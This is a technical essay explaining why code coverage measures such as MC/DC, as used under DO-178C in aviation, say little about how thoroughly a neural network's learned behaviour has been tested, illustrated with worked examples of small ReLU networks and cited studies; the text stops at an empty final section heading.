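# Why code coverage does not measure test completeness for neural-network software

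## What code coverage measures and why testers rely on it

Structural code coverage is the share of a program's statements, branches or conditions that a set of tests has executed. If a program has 200 statements and the tests run 180 of them, statement coverage is 90 percent. Developers of aircraft, spacecraft and other safety-critical systems use coverage to judge whether they have tested their software enough, and they usually aim for 100 percent on the most critical software.

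Some software systems now contain a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers set during training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The network runs almost all of its code on every input, so one or a few tests can bring coverage to 100 percent while checking very little of what the network has learned. This is a real loss for testers, because coverage is quite useful for ordinary software.

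### Statements, branches and conditions

Full statement coverage means that every executable statement in the program has run at least once during testing. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) shows how weak this requirement is with a two-line program. The first line divides z by x if x is greater than 1 and y is 0. The second line then adds 1 to z if z is now 2 or y is greater than 1.

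The single input x = 2, y = 0, z = 4 executes both the division and the addition, which gives full statement coverage. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first line by mistake, the same input would produce the same result, so the test would not reveal the error.

Branch coverage is stricter because tests must send the program both ways at every fork. An "if" therefore needs one test in which its expression is true and another in which it is false, even when there is no "else". Aviation standards use a similar measure called decision coverage. A decision is any expression that comes out true or false, and its conditions are the smallest true-or-false parts that it combines with "and", "or" and "not". Full decision coverage means that every decision has come out both ways and the tests have used every entry and exit point in the program. A line that only stores the value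 of "b or c" in a variable contains a decision but no fork, so the two measures can differ there.

Neither measure shows whether the tests have checked the effect of each condition inside a decision. For example, *7.21*, a topic in NASA's software engineering handbook, includes a requirement that the software store the current time if the mode is STANDBY and the status is either ENABLED or ACTIVE. If a stands for the mode being STANDBY, b for the status being ENABLED and c for the status being ACTIVE, the decision is "a and (b or c)". Two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, exercise both outcomes of the decision. But they would give the same results if the programmer had forgotten the status and written only "a".

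Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes this gap. It includes decision coverage and also requires tests that make every condition both true and false and show that each condition can independently change the outcome of its decision. In the strict form of the rule, showing this for a condition takes two tests that differ only in that condition and give opposite outcomes. Four tests are enough for the example. The letters in each test's name give the values of a, b and c in order.

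| Test | a | b | c | a and (b or c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | true |
| FTF | false | true | false | false |
| TFF | true | false | false | false |
| TFT | true | false | true | true |

TTF and FTF differ only in a, and the outcome changes from true to false, so this pair shows that a independently affects the outcome. For b, the pair is TTF and TFF. For c, it is TFF and TFT, where the outcome changes from false to true. Because TTF and TFF each belong to two pairs, the three conditions need only four tests. In general, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests.

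The purpose of MC/DC is to avoid testing every combination of conditions, which takes 2<sup>n</sup> tests for n conditions. Three conditions need only eight tests, but 36 need about 69 billion, or nearly 22 years of work at 100 tests a second. MC/DC needs a minimum of 37 tests for the same 36 conditions. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of roughly 20,000 logical expressions in five highly critical airborne systems, two of which had 36 conditions or more. Over 16,000 had just one condition, and for those MC/DC adds nothing to decision coverage.

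Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, traces MC/DC to a compromise. The committee that wrote the aviation software standard wanted developers to fully explore the logic of the most critical software, but accepted that this was impractical. It instead borrowed a technique from hardware testing that three aircraft programmes had already tried on software. Regulators have since also accepted a looser variant, which Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues (2007), in *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study*, call masking MC/DC. It allows several conditions to change between two tests, provided the logic shows that only one of them can have influenced the outcome.

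MC/DC catches many mistakes but misses some, even in a decision this small. If the programmer leaves out c, the test TFT fails. If the programmer writes "or" instead of "and", FTF fails. But if the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(a and b) or c", all four tests pass, and the same three pairs give full MC/DC on the faulty code. The faulty program stores the time whenever the status is ACTIVE, whatever the mode. Only a test with a false and c true would expose the mistake, and none of the four tests has that combination.

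### When to stop testing

Testers can't try every input to a program unless it is very small. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible inputs, and a machine that ran a billion of them every second would need more than 580 years. Hayhurst and colleagues say that the statistical methods factories use to control the quality of physical parts don't apply to software, and they consider this one reason the industry relies on structural coverage.

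Testers need a rule for deciding when a set of tests is sufficient, which is called an adequacy criterion. One such criterion requires the tests to execute every statement, and a more demanding one requires them to achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A coverage figure is a measurement, and it becomes a criterion when someone sets the value at which testing may end.

A test set is complete if it leaves no required or possible behaviour of the software untested in a way that matters. Meeting a coverage criterion does not establish this. Incomplete coverage does reveal a gap in the tests, because no test has checked a statement that never ran. But coverage of a statement shows only that it ran at least once, with at least one set of values. NASA's guidance to its software assurance staff includes the same warning, that executing code does not mean it has been tested in every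 situation.

In a second example from Hayhurst and colleagues, a program must switch an output on when altitude is greater than 2,500. The decision has a single condition, so two tests, one at altitude 25 and one at 32,000, give full MC/DC. Both tests would still pass if a programmer had typed 25,000 by mistake. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501, which would check that the output switches on at the right altitude. Testers choose those values from the requirement, since the coverage figure doesn't show that they are needed. Coverage is based on the code's structure, which includes the comparison but not the number inside it. This matters a great deal for neural networks, which consist mostly of numbers.

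### Coverage in the aviation standard DO-178C

Civil aviation uses coverage for a narrower purpose than its critics often suppose. The governing document is DO-178C, published in December 2011 by RTCA, an American body that drafts aviation standards (the European edition is ED-12C). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to show that airborne software meets the regulations. The FAA's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) sets out the terms.

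How much coverage a piece of software needs depends on its design assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E based on the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft (Holloway and Graydon, 2018, *Explicate ’78*). Level A, the most critical, requires MC/DC, decision coverage and statement coverage. Level B requires decision and statement coverage, and Level C requires only statement coverage. Level D requires no structural coverage, and Level E has no objectives at all. It makes sense to demand more where more is at stake, but the official reasons for these particular steps are thin, and the steps rest on the committee's judgement and experience. Holloway found that the published rationale for Level C is only that statement coverage was "deemed satisfactory".

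The coverage figure gets its value from the order of work. Developers first write requirements, drawing on a safety assessment that other standards govern. Testers then derive tests and their expected results from those requirements, and check that every requirement has tests. They wait until then to measure how much of the code the tests executed. Coverage analysis is therefore a check on the tests, and Holloway is scathing about people who speak of "MC/DC testing" as if it were a way of testing software.

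When the analysis finds code that no test has run, the testers must find out why the requirements-based tests missed it, and they must base any new test on a requirement rather than on the code. A tester who takes the expected result from the code tends to confirm whatever the code does, including its mistakes. Reading the code also won't reveal a requirement that the programmer forgot to implement, because the code for it doesn't exist. For the same reason, a program can reach 100 percent coverage with a required function missing, so testers separately check that every requirement has a test.

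NASA's *SWE-189*, another page of the handbook, lists what a gap in coverage can mean:

- a requirement is missing: the code does something essential that nobody wrote down;
- a test is missing: the requirement exists, but no test checks this part of it;
- the code is extraneous or dead: it traces to no requirement, and the software doesn't need it;
- the code is deactivated: it belongs to some other configuration of the system and should not run in this one.

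Depending on the explanation, the project can write the missing requirement or the missing test. It may leave dead or deactivated code untested, but it should then make sure that the code cannot run by accident. For safety-critical components, NASA's *SWE-219* sets the target at 100 percent MC/DC, and a project that falls short has to justify the shortfall and obtain a waiver. Coverage is most useful in this role, because engineers can trace a low figure to a particular line of code and have to explain the gap.

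Code that traces to no requirement is a particular concern because it can produce unintended behaviour, meaning behaviour that no requirement calls for. Tests written from requirements are poorly suited to finding it, since nobody writes a test for a function they don't know about. The standard's drafters turned to structural coverage partly for this reason. In supporting papers quoted by Hayhurst and colleagues, they argued that requirements-based tests show that the software does everything it should, while coverage analysis shows that those same tests reached and adequately tested all of the code. Together, the two leave little room for code with some other purpose. The drafters claimed only "a greater level of confidence" from this, which is suitably modest. The argument works to the extent that unintended behaviour comes from extra lines or branches that the tests leave unexecuted. That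 is often a fair assumption for hand-written software, but it fails for the misplaced brackets and the mistyped altitude, because those errors add no code.

A research report for the FAA describes structural coverage analysis as an objective measure of the completeness of the requirements-based tests. Here "completeness" means only that the tests have exercised all of the code's structure to the depth the software level requires. DO-178C leaves the completeness of the requirements themselves to the separate safety assessment, and Holloway stresses how much depends on that division of labour. If a necessary safety requirement is missing, the software can still be dangerous even when it satisfies every requirement it has and its tests achieve full MC/DC.

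### Neural networks in outline

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and puts out another list, perhaps one score for each kind of bird the photograph might show. In between are layers of simple units called neurons. In the plainest design, each neuron takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies each one by a constant called a weight, adds up the products together with one further constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation for that input:

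activation = f(w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub> + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the bias, which engineers usually count among the weights. A common choice for f is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For example, a neuron with inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −3, and bias 1 has a total of 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so its activation is 0. If the second weight were −1, the total and the activation would both be 1.

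One such neuron can do very little, but Goodloe points out in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that many networks have thousands of them in more than a hundred layers, which makes the networks hard to follow. The inference code is the program that applies a network's fixed weights to an input to produce an output. Programmers write it much as they write any other software.

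A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets a neural network's weights. In supervised learning, which Goodloe considers probably the most common approach that engineers propose for safety-critical systems, they collect training data, which are examples labelled with the right answers, such as photographs of birds labelled with their species. Starting from some initial weights, the algorithm runs the network on the examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats these steps many times. The engineers influence the result by choosing the examples, the arrangement of the layers, and settings such as the size of each adjustment.

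The engineers want a network that generalises, meaning that it gives right answers for inputs that were not in the training data. To estimate how well it does so, they hold back some of their examples as a test set and run the trained network on those. A network that names the bird correctly in 9,700 of 10,000 held-back photographs has a test accuracy of 97 percent. This differs from testing under DO-178C, where a requirement determines the correct output for each test. A photograph in the test set has only its label, and the set as a whole yields an error rate for inputs that resemble the ones the engineers happened to collect.

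## Where a trained network's behaviour comes from

Engineers write the training code for a neural network and collect its training data. Training sets the network's weights, and the inference code applies those weights to each new input. Most of what the trained network does depends on its weights, but coverage tools measure only the code.

Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020), in *Final Report AFE 87*, expect the first neural networks in commercial aviation to stop learning before they enter service. Their report comes from a joint project of aircraft makers, suppliers, the FAA and NASA. An aircraft using such a network would carry the inference code and fixed weights. The training code and data would stay with the developer, but mistakes in them could still affect the aircraft through the weights.

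### A short program and a long list of numbers

Inference code can be very short. Carlini's *chat gpt 2 in c* presents a C program of about 3,000 bytes that runs GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. About 1,000 bytes do the arithmetic, 900 define the layers and their arrangement, and the rest handles text and loads files. The program can run both the small version of GPT-2 and the much larger XL version because it reads the weights from a file. Running XL on a long text can take around 100 gigabytes of memory, almost all of it to store numbers.

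Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying a layer's inputs by a matrix of weights gives all of that layer's weighted sums at once. A function such as ReLU then changes each sum separately. In *TensorFuzz*, Odena and Goodfellow (2018) point out that the library code for these steps may contain many branches, but that many of them depend on the size of the matrices. The network's layout fixes that size, so different inputs often run the same lines and take the same branches, even when the outputs are very different.

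A network that estimates a helicopter's weight during take-off shows how developers can use this separation. Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) built it, in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, because helicopters have no on-board sensor for their own weight. Its input is 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, at 25 successive moments. The inference code consists of fixed-length loops that multiply matrices, plus some branches for clamp, a function that works like ReLU but also caps values at 1.

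Valot and colleagues store the weights as a "parameter data item". This is DO-178C's term for separately managed data that influence what the software does without changing its executable code. They expect the weights to change more often than the algorithm. When they retrain the network, they can install new weights without changing the code or the records that support its approval.

The code must still cope with any weights it might receive. Valot and colleagues therefore limit the size of the weights and show mathematically that the intermediate results stay within the range the computer can store. This does not show whether the estimates are accurate. Because they cannot state the correct output for a given input in advance, they require the average error to be below 3 percent of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight. It was 1.9 percent on a test set of 2,110 samples. That result applies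 only to the weights they tested, so the error would need to be measured again after retraining.

The networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, are a larger example. *Reluplex* (2017) describes 45 of them, each with five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers (the layers between input and output). Because they have the same layout, one inference program can run them all by loading different weights. Each network scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn, and the lowest score is the best.

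The researchers checked whether "clear of conflict" could get the worst score when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. They found that it could in 35 of the networks they checked, and proved that it could not in one. They later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The networks are meant to differ, since each handles a different combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. These differences are in the weights, so a coverage report on the shared program would not show them.

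### One program, two networks

The following example is small enough to check by hand. A vehicle has two sensors with readings x1 and x2, and the requirement is "brake if x1 and x2 differ by more than 1". The network has two hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

If x1 is larger, h1 equals the difference and h2 is 0. If x2 is larger, h2 equals the difference and h1 is 0. Either way, h1 + h2 is the size of the difference.

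Network A brakes if h1 + h2 − 1 is above 0, which is exactly what the requirement says. Network B has one wrong weight, −1 instead of 1 for h2, so it brakes if h1 − h2 − 1 is above 0. Both networks use the same inference code:

```
for j = 1 to 2:
    total = w[j][1]*x1 + w[j][2]*x2 + w[j][3]
    if total > 0:
        h[j] = total
    else:
        h[j] = 0
out = w[3][1]*h[1] + w[3][2]*h[2] + w[3][3]
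if out > 0:
    brake
else:
    do not brake
```

The program reads nine numbers from the table w, two weights and a bias for each of the three neurons. In network A they are (1, −1, 0) for the first hidden neuron, (−1, 1, 0) for the second and (1, 1, −1) for the output neuron. Network B differs only in the output neuron, which has (1, −1, −1).

Suppose a tester tries the inputs (3,1) and (1,1). The table shows the results for both and for a third input that the tester leaves out.

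| Input (x1, x2) | Required | h1 | h2 | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,1) | brake | 2 | 0 | 1, brakes | 1, brakes |
| (1,1) | do not brake | 0 | 0 | −1, does not brake | −1, does not brake |
| (1,3) | brake | 0 | 2 | 1, brakes | −3, does not brake |

Both networks pass the first two tests, (3,1) and (1,1). With (3,1), the first hidden neuron takes the "if" branch, the second takes the "else" branch, and the vehicle brakes. With (1,1), the program reaches the only remaining statement, "do not brake". Together, the two tests run every statement and take both branches of every decision. Each decision has a single condition, so the tests also achieve full MC/DC.

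Yet network B fails whenever x2 exceeds x1 by more than 1, for example at (1,3). If the two readings are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 10, it fails on 40.5 percent of inputs.

The coverage figure does not reflect this because the loop uses the same lines for both hidden neurons. Once the "if" branch has run for the first neuron, the tool counts it as covered, even though it has never run for the second. In a network with 300 ReLU neurons, the same line can run for all 300. If the programmer wrote ReLU as "the larger of total and 0", the loop would not contain an "if" branch at all.

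Coverage would be more effective if a programmer had written the rule directly, as "if x1 − x2 > 1 or x2 − x1 > 1, brake". Full MC/DC of that line requires three tests, one of which must make the second condition true, as (1,3) does. The network's code has no separate condition for the second half of the rule, which depends instead on the weights of h2.

A careful tester would probably include (1,3) anyway, because "differ" applies in both directions. But coverage analysis is supposed to catch cases that a less careful tester forgets, and here it would show no gap if (1,3) were missing.

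### Full line coverage from ten inputs

The point that neural networks reach full code coverage very easily goes back to Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*. They ran ten randomly chosen test inputs through each of 15 networks, three for each of five tasks. Line coverage, the share of lines that have run, was 100 percent for all 15 networks, and for most of them a single input was enough.

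They also measured neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. They rescaled activations to between 0 and 1 where necessary and set the threshold at 0.75. On the same ten inputs, neuron coverage ranged from 0.3 to 33.1 percent.

| Task | Neurons in each network | Line coverage | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 52; 148; 268 | 100% | 32.7%; 33.1%; 25.7% |
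| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 14,888; 16,168; 94,059 | 100% | 1.5%; 1.1%; 0.3% |
| Steering a car | 1,560; 1,560; 844 | 100% | 2.5%; 3.1%; 3.9% |
| Malicious PDF files | 402; 602; 802 | 100% | 19.8%; 17.3%; 17.3% |
| Malicious Android apps | 402; 102; 212 | 100% | 16.8%; 10%; 28.6% |

The 100 percent figures cover only the Python code that Pei and colleagues used to train and test the networks. Their programs relied on TensorFlow, which does much of its arithmetic in compiled code that a count of Python lines leaves out. Line coverage is also a weak measure, close to statement coverage, and they did not report branch coverage or MC/DC. The experiment therefore shows that one kind of code coverage reaches its maximum almost at once. For the compiled code, the case rests mainly on Odena and Goodfellow's argument that most of its branches don't depend on the input values.

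A lower threshold would give higher neuron coverage percentages. Still, neuron coverage kept rising after line coverage had reached 100 percent, which took only ten images. When Pei and colleagues ran all 10,000 MNIST test images through the three digit networks, neuron coverage reached 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 percent. Line coverage therefore cannot be used to tell the 10,000-image test set from the ten-image one.

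The comparison supports the claim that neuron coverage is harder to max out. It doesn't support Pei and colleagues' stronger conclusion that neuron coverage is a much better measure of how thorough the tests are, because a measure can be hard to max out and still have little to do with faults.

They also found real cases like the missing test (1,3). In one, a network for steering a car correctly turned left on a photograph of a road, but on a slightly darker version it turned right, which would have taken the car into the guard rail. Both pictures go through the same sequence of multiplications, so after a test of the first, code coverage would show no obvious gap to suggest testing the second.

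### How mistakes in data become faults

Goodloe writes that in machine learning "the data is the algorithm". This is a slight exaggeration, because engineers also choose the layout and the training settings, but a gap in the training data could easily cause an error like the braking network's wrong weight.

Suppose the two hidden neurons already have the right weights, and training only has to set the three numbers in the output neuron. Suppose also that the engineers collected only examples in which x1 is at least as large as x2. Then h2 is 0 in every example. The network multiplies the weight for h2 by 0, so changing that weight does not affect the outputs or the error, and training leaves it at its starting value.

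If the starting value is −1, the result can be network B. If it is 0.5, the vehicle brakes too late when x2 is larger, because the difference has to exceed 2 instead of 1. Training can still get the other two numbers right, and the network will then do well on every example that resembles the training data. Holding back some of the examples as a test set doesn't reveal the fault, because they have the same gap, so network B would score 100 percent on them.

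Wrong labels can produce the same fault. Suppose the data do contain examples like (1,3), but someone has labelled them "do not brake". Training then lowers the weight for h2, because this reduces the error on those examples. The fault arises even though the training code has no bug.

Pei and colleagues trained two networks with the same layout to recognise handwritten digits, one on the 60,000 MNIST training images and the other on a copy in which they had relabelled 30 percent of the 9s as 1s. They then generated images that the first network read as a 9 and the second as a 1, and searched the training data for the most similar images. This identified 95.6 percent of the mislabelled images. However, the method needed a second network trained on correctly labelled data, which engineers who suspect their own labels may not have.

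Data can go wrong in many other ways. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, describes problems such as too little data, data that don't represent future inputs, and deliberate tampering. Redman and colleagues add that recorded data often have missing values, which developers may fill with an average, a constant or an estimate from neighbouring values. Each of these choices can affect the weights. A network trained on only part of its operating range may also respond unexpectedly outside that part.

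The training code can have ordinary bugs as well. Zhang and colleagues distinguish typing errors in the code from a badly chosen or configured algorithm. They also warn of bugs in the framework, the library that supplies ready-made training algorithms. Coverage of the training code could help find some of these bugs by revealing lines that no test had run. But a training program can run exactly the same lines whether the labels are right or wrong.

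Redman and colleagues say that datasets replace traditional written requirements in machine learning. A gap in the data is therefore like a missing requirement. But coverage analysis reveals a missing requirement only through code that no test has run, and a gap in the training data creates no such code, because the inference loop has the same lines with or without the missing examples.

Reading the weights is not much help either. The wrong number in network B is fairly easy to spot because there are only nine numbers and the rule should work the same way in both directions. Redman and colleagues point out that engineers may be able to extract all the weights and connections from a large network, but these don't describe what the network is supposed to do.

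When engineers find a fault in a trained network's behaviour, they usually have to correct it through training. One of the ACAS Xu networks was supposed to advise either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" when the vertical separation was large and its previous advice had been "weak left". *Reluplex* gives an input for which the network advised neither. Simulations had already shown the same problem, and the developers planned to retrain the network to fix it. Retraining can change any of the weights, including those that produce behaviour that earlier tests confirmed, so engineers need to repeat those tests even though the inference code is the same.

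## The argument against code coverage, premise by premise

Much of the case against code coverage for neural networks comes from aviation engineers, who want to put networks on aircraft and whose standards require coverage. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023), of the aircraft electronics maker Collins Aerospace, lists three failures of coverage. It is too easy to reach 100 percent on a neural network, coverage can't detect unintended behaviour, and it can't detect missing requirements or insufficient data. Cofer adds that the usual practice of tracing software to its requirements doesn't help, because no layer, neuron, weight or line of code represents a design choice made to meet a specific requirement.

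With the unstated steps filled in, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Full coverage is informative only if coverage tends to stay low while important behaviour is untested.
2. In ordinary software it does, because different required behaviours tend to sit in different code.
3. In ordinary software, coverage also exposes unintended behaviour, because each piece of code should trace to a requirement, and tests based on requirements tend not to run code that doesn't.
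4. In a neural network, all inputs run through the same code, and neither the weights nor the lines of code trace to particular requirements.
5. Therefore, full code coverage of a neural network is almost no evidence of how much learned behaviour the tests have checked.

### When full coverage is evidence

The first premise follows from what it takes for anything to count as evidence. Suppose that half of all test sets for some program leave a serious gap, and that sets without a gap always reach full coverage, while sets with a gap reach it only one time in five. Out of 100 test sets, 50 without a gap and 10 with one then reach full coverage. A tester who sees full coverage can lower the estimated chance of a gap from 50 percent to 10 in 60, or about 17 percent. If sets with a gap also always reached full coverage, the estimate would stay at 50 percent.

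Testers don't know these proportions in practice, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact numbers. It applies only to full coverage, because coverage below 100% means the tests left some code unrun, in a neural network's program as in any other.

### How well coverage works for ordinary software

Ashmore and Banks (2021), in *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, set out what makes coverage work for traditional software. The requirements are complete, and engineers can break them down until each applies to a unit of code whose behaviour is closely linked to its structure. Measuring the coverage must also be practical. If one function calculates the fuel reserve and another warns about the landing gear, tests that ignore the landing gear leave the second function unexecuted, which lowers the coverage figure.

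One objection is that coverage never proved completeness for ordinary software either, so it is unfair to hold this against it for networks. The evidence that coverage is a weak guide is fairly strong. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) drew 31,000 random test sets from the developer-written tests for five large Java programs, the biggest with about 724,000 lines. Each set contained between 3 and 3,000 tests.

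To estimate how well each set finds faults, they used mutants, which are copies of a program with a small planted fault such as a changed constant or a reversed condition. They ranked the sets by the share of mutants each one detected and compared this ranking with the ranking by coverage. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are the same, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

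When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored the size of the test sets, the correlation τ between coverage and mutant detection was between 0.79 and 0.95. But larger sets tend to have higher coverage and detect more mutants. When they compared only sets with the same number of tests, the correlation was usually low to moderate. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to practically zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size of the sets and the type of coverage. Stricter coverage measures hardly improved the correlation, because the test sets ranked in nearly the same order as they did by statement coverage.

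Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage may be a sign of inadequate tests, but that high coverage doesn't show that tests are effective. They also suggested that aviation's MC/DC requirement may add cost without improving quality. Their data don't fully support that suggestion, because they measured a similar criterion rather than MC/DC itself, and their random test sets rarely reached very high coverage, while the aviation standard requires 100 percent. Some earlier studies had found that coverage makes a difference only when it is very high.

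Gopinath and colleagues reached a result more favourable to coverage in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), which compared test sets across about 250 Java projects instead of within a few. Statement coverage was the best predictor of how many mutants a project's tests detected, and also accounting for the number of tests did not improve the prediction.

Gopinath and Holmes later tried to explain the conflict together, in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen et al., 2020). They and their coauthors argue that researchers shouldn't hold the number of tests fixed. Coverage and the number of tests rise together, so fixing the number makes coverage look less important, even if the developer wrote more tests in order to raise coverage. Developers also don't set out to write a fixed number of tests.

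Chen and colleagues then ran a different experiment on 231 real faults. They went through the developers' tests in random order, kept each one that raised coverage, and compared the resulting set with the same number of tests picked purely at random. On average, the tests picked for coverage were more likely to reveal the fault. However, when they reduced a test set that revealed a fault while keeping full coverage, the smaller set often missed the fault.

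For ordinary software, coverage is a useful guide to which test to add next but a poor guarantee that the tests are good enough. For a neural network, it is not a useful guide either, because after one or a few inputs no further input can raise it. A tester who keeps only tests that raise coverage will stop there. Every larger test set has the same coverage, so coverage cannot be correlated with the number of faults found. The studies disagree about how strong this correlation is in ordinary software, but all of them needed test sets with different coverage to measure it.

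### How coverage exposes unintended behaviour

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) notes that DO-248C, a companion document that answers questions about the aviation standard, lists helping to show the "absence of unintended functions" as one purpose of coverage analysis. Suppose a programmer leaves a maintenance command in a program, so that a valve opens whenever an operator enters 7391. No requirement mentions the command, so no requirements-based test is likely to enter that number. The line that opens the valve stays unexecuted, and coverage analysis flags it for an engineer.

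This works only for unintended behaviour that has its own code, as the misplaced brackets and the mistyped altitude showed. The third premise is therefore true of that important kind of unintended behaviour and false of others.

The kind of unintended behaviour that coverage can catch largely disappears in a neural network. In a 2022 talk, *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, Cofer points out that engineers normally associate unintended behaviour with something identifiable, such as specific lines of code, but that in machine learning it may emerge from the training data. If some training photographs show a stop sign with a small yellow sticker, and someone has labelled them "speed limit", the network may learn to misread any stop sign with such a sticker. This behaviour is as unwanted as the maintenance command, but it adds no code for a coverage tool to find.

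Such behaviour can occur without anyone planting it. Cofer looks for it in three places: inputs that fall between the training examples, small disturbances to an input, and inputs near the edge of the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. Cofer also describes a check of a Boeing aircraft collision-avoidance network. As expected, the network always turned away from another aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

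The researchers found this by analysing the network mathematically with a tool called Marabou. A coverage report would have given them no reason to look at oncoming aircraft. In their industry report, Redman and colleagues similarly conclude that neither traceability nor coverage analysis can show that a learned system is free of unintended functions.

### The same code for every input

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, state that a single test case can achieve 100 percent coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, accept that developers can meet the standard's coverage targets for neural-network code, but conclude that the resulting figures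 are not representative of it. They cite the *DeepXplore* measurement as evidence that one input can be enough.

The claim about a single test needs two qualifications. "Exercising" a neuron here means only calculating its activation, which may be zero. A single test also can't take both sides of a branch, so a program that ends with "brake" or "do not brake" needs at least two tests for full branch coverage. The argument requires only that the number of tests needed for full coverage be tiny compared with the variety of the learned behaviour, so needing two tests instead of one doesn't affect it.

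Some networks do have larger branches, because they send different inputs to different sub-networks. Coverage can show that a sub-network has never run if each one has its own code, but not if they share code and differ only in their weights. In either case, once a sub-network has processed one input, coverage of its code provides little more information.

### Writing each ReLU as a branch

A better objection is that the problem lies in how programmers write the code. ReLU is a choice between two cases, so a programmer could give every neuron its own "if" instead of running them all through one loop. Branch coverage would then require each neuron to be on (with a positive total) in at least one test and off in another. That requirement would have exposed the missing test in the braking network.

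Branch coverage is a real but limited improvement. A network with n ReLU neurons has 2n branch outcomes, and every input produces exactly one outcome for each neuron. Any first test therefore covers half of them, and in the best case a second test covers the rest. Odena and Goodfellow cite an experiment in which 25 randomly chosen images were enough to activate nearly all the neurons in a digit-recognition network.

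Tests can also switch every neuron on and off and still miss a serious fault. Suppose a machine has two temperature sensors and a cooling fan. The fan's setting should be the number of degrees by which the hotter sensor exceeds 50, or 0 if neither does. A network calculates it as follows:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − 50)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − 50)

setting = h1 + h2

| Readings (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | Network's setting | Required setting |
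|---|---|---|---|---|
| (70, 40) | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| (40, 70) | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| (40, 40) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (70, 70) | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

The inputs (70, 40) and (40, 70) switch each neuron both on and off, which gives full branch coverage, and the network passes both tests. But it is wrong whenever both sensors are above 50, which is a quarter of all cases if the readings are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 100. Training could easily produce this fault, because these weights would fit the data perfectly if no training example had both sensors above 50.

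Path coverage would catch this fault. It requires a test for every route through the program, which here means every combination of neurons that are on and off. The fan network has four combinations, and of the four inputs, only (70, 70) turns both neurons on. But n neurons can have up to 2<sup>n</sup> combinations, which is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> for the 300 neurons in one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks.

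The true number is smaller, because some combinations can't occur. In the braking network, for example, the two hidden neurons can never both be on. Geometry gives a better limit. Each neuron in the first layer divides the space of possible inputs into two parts with a flat boundary. With d inputs, n such boundaries can produce at most this many regions:

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. For 5 inputs and a layer of 50 neurons, the limit is 2,369,936, whereas 2<sup>50</sup> is about 10<sup>15</sup>. Each later layer can divide every existing region into at most the same number of parts. Six layers of 50 neurons therefore allow at most about 1.8 × 10<sup>38</sup> combinations. This is far below 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, but testing all 1.8 × 10<sup>38</sup> at a billion tests a second would still take more than 10<sup>21</sup> years.

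Testing every combination once would still not be exhaustive. Within one combination, the network reduces to a linear formula, and a test checks that formula at only one point. A slightly wrong weight can give an acceptable answer at that point and a bad one elsewhere, much as the mistyped altitude of 25,000 passed two tests far from the threshold.

Rewriting the program also changes what the tool measures. A network with ReLU written as an "if" might have 50 percent branch coverage when an otherwise identical one that uses "the larger of total and 0" has 100 percent. The useful information is which neurons were on and off, and a tool can record that without anyone rewriting the program.

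### Tracing weights to requirements

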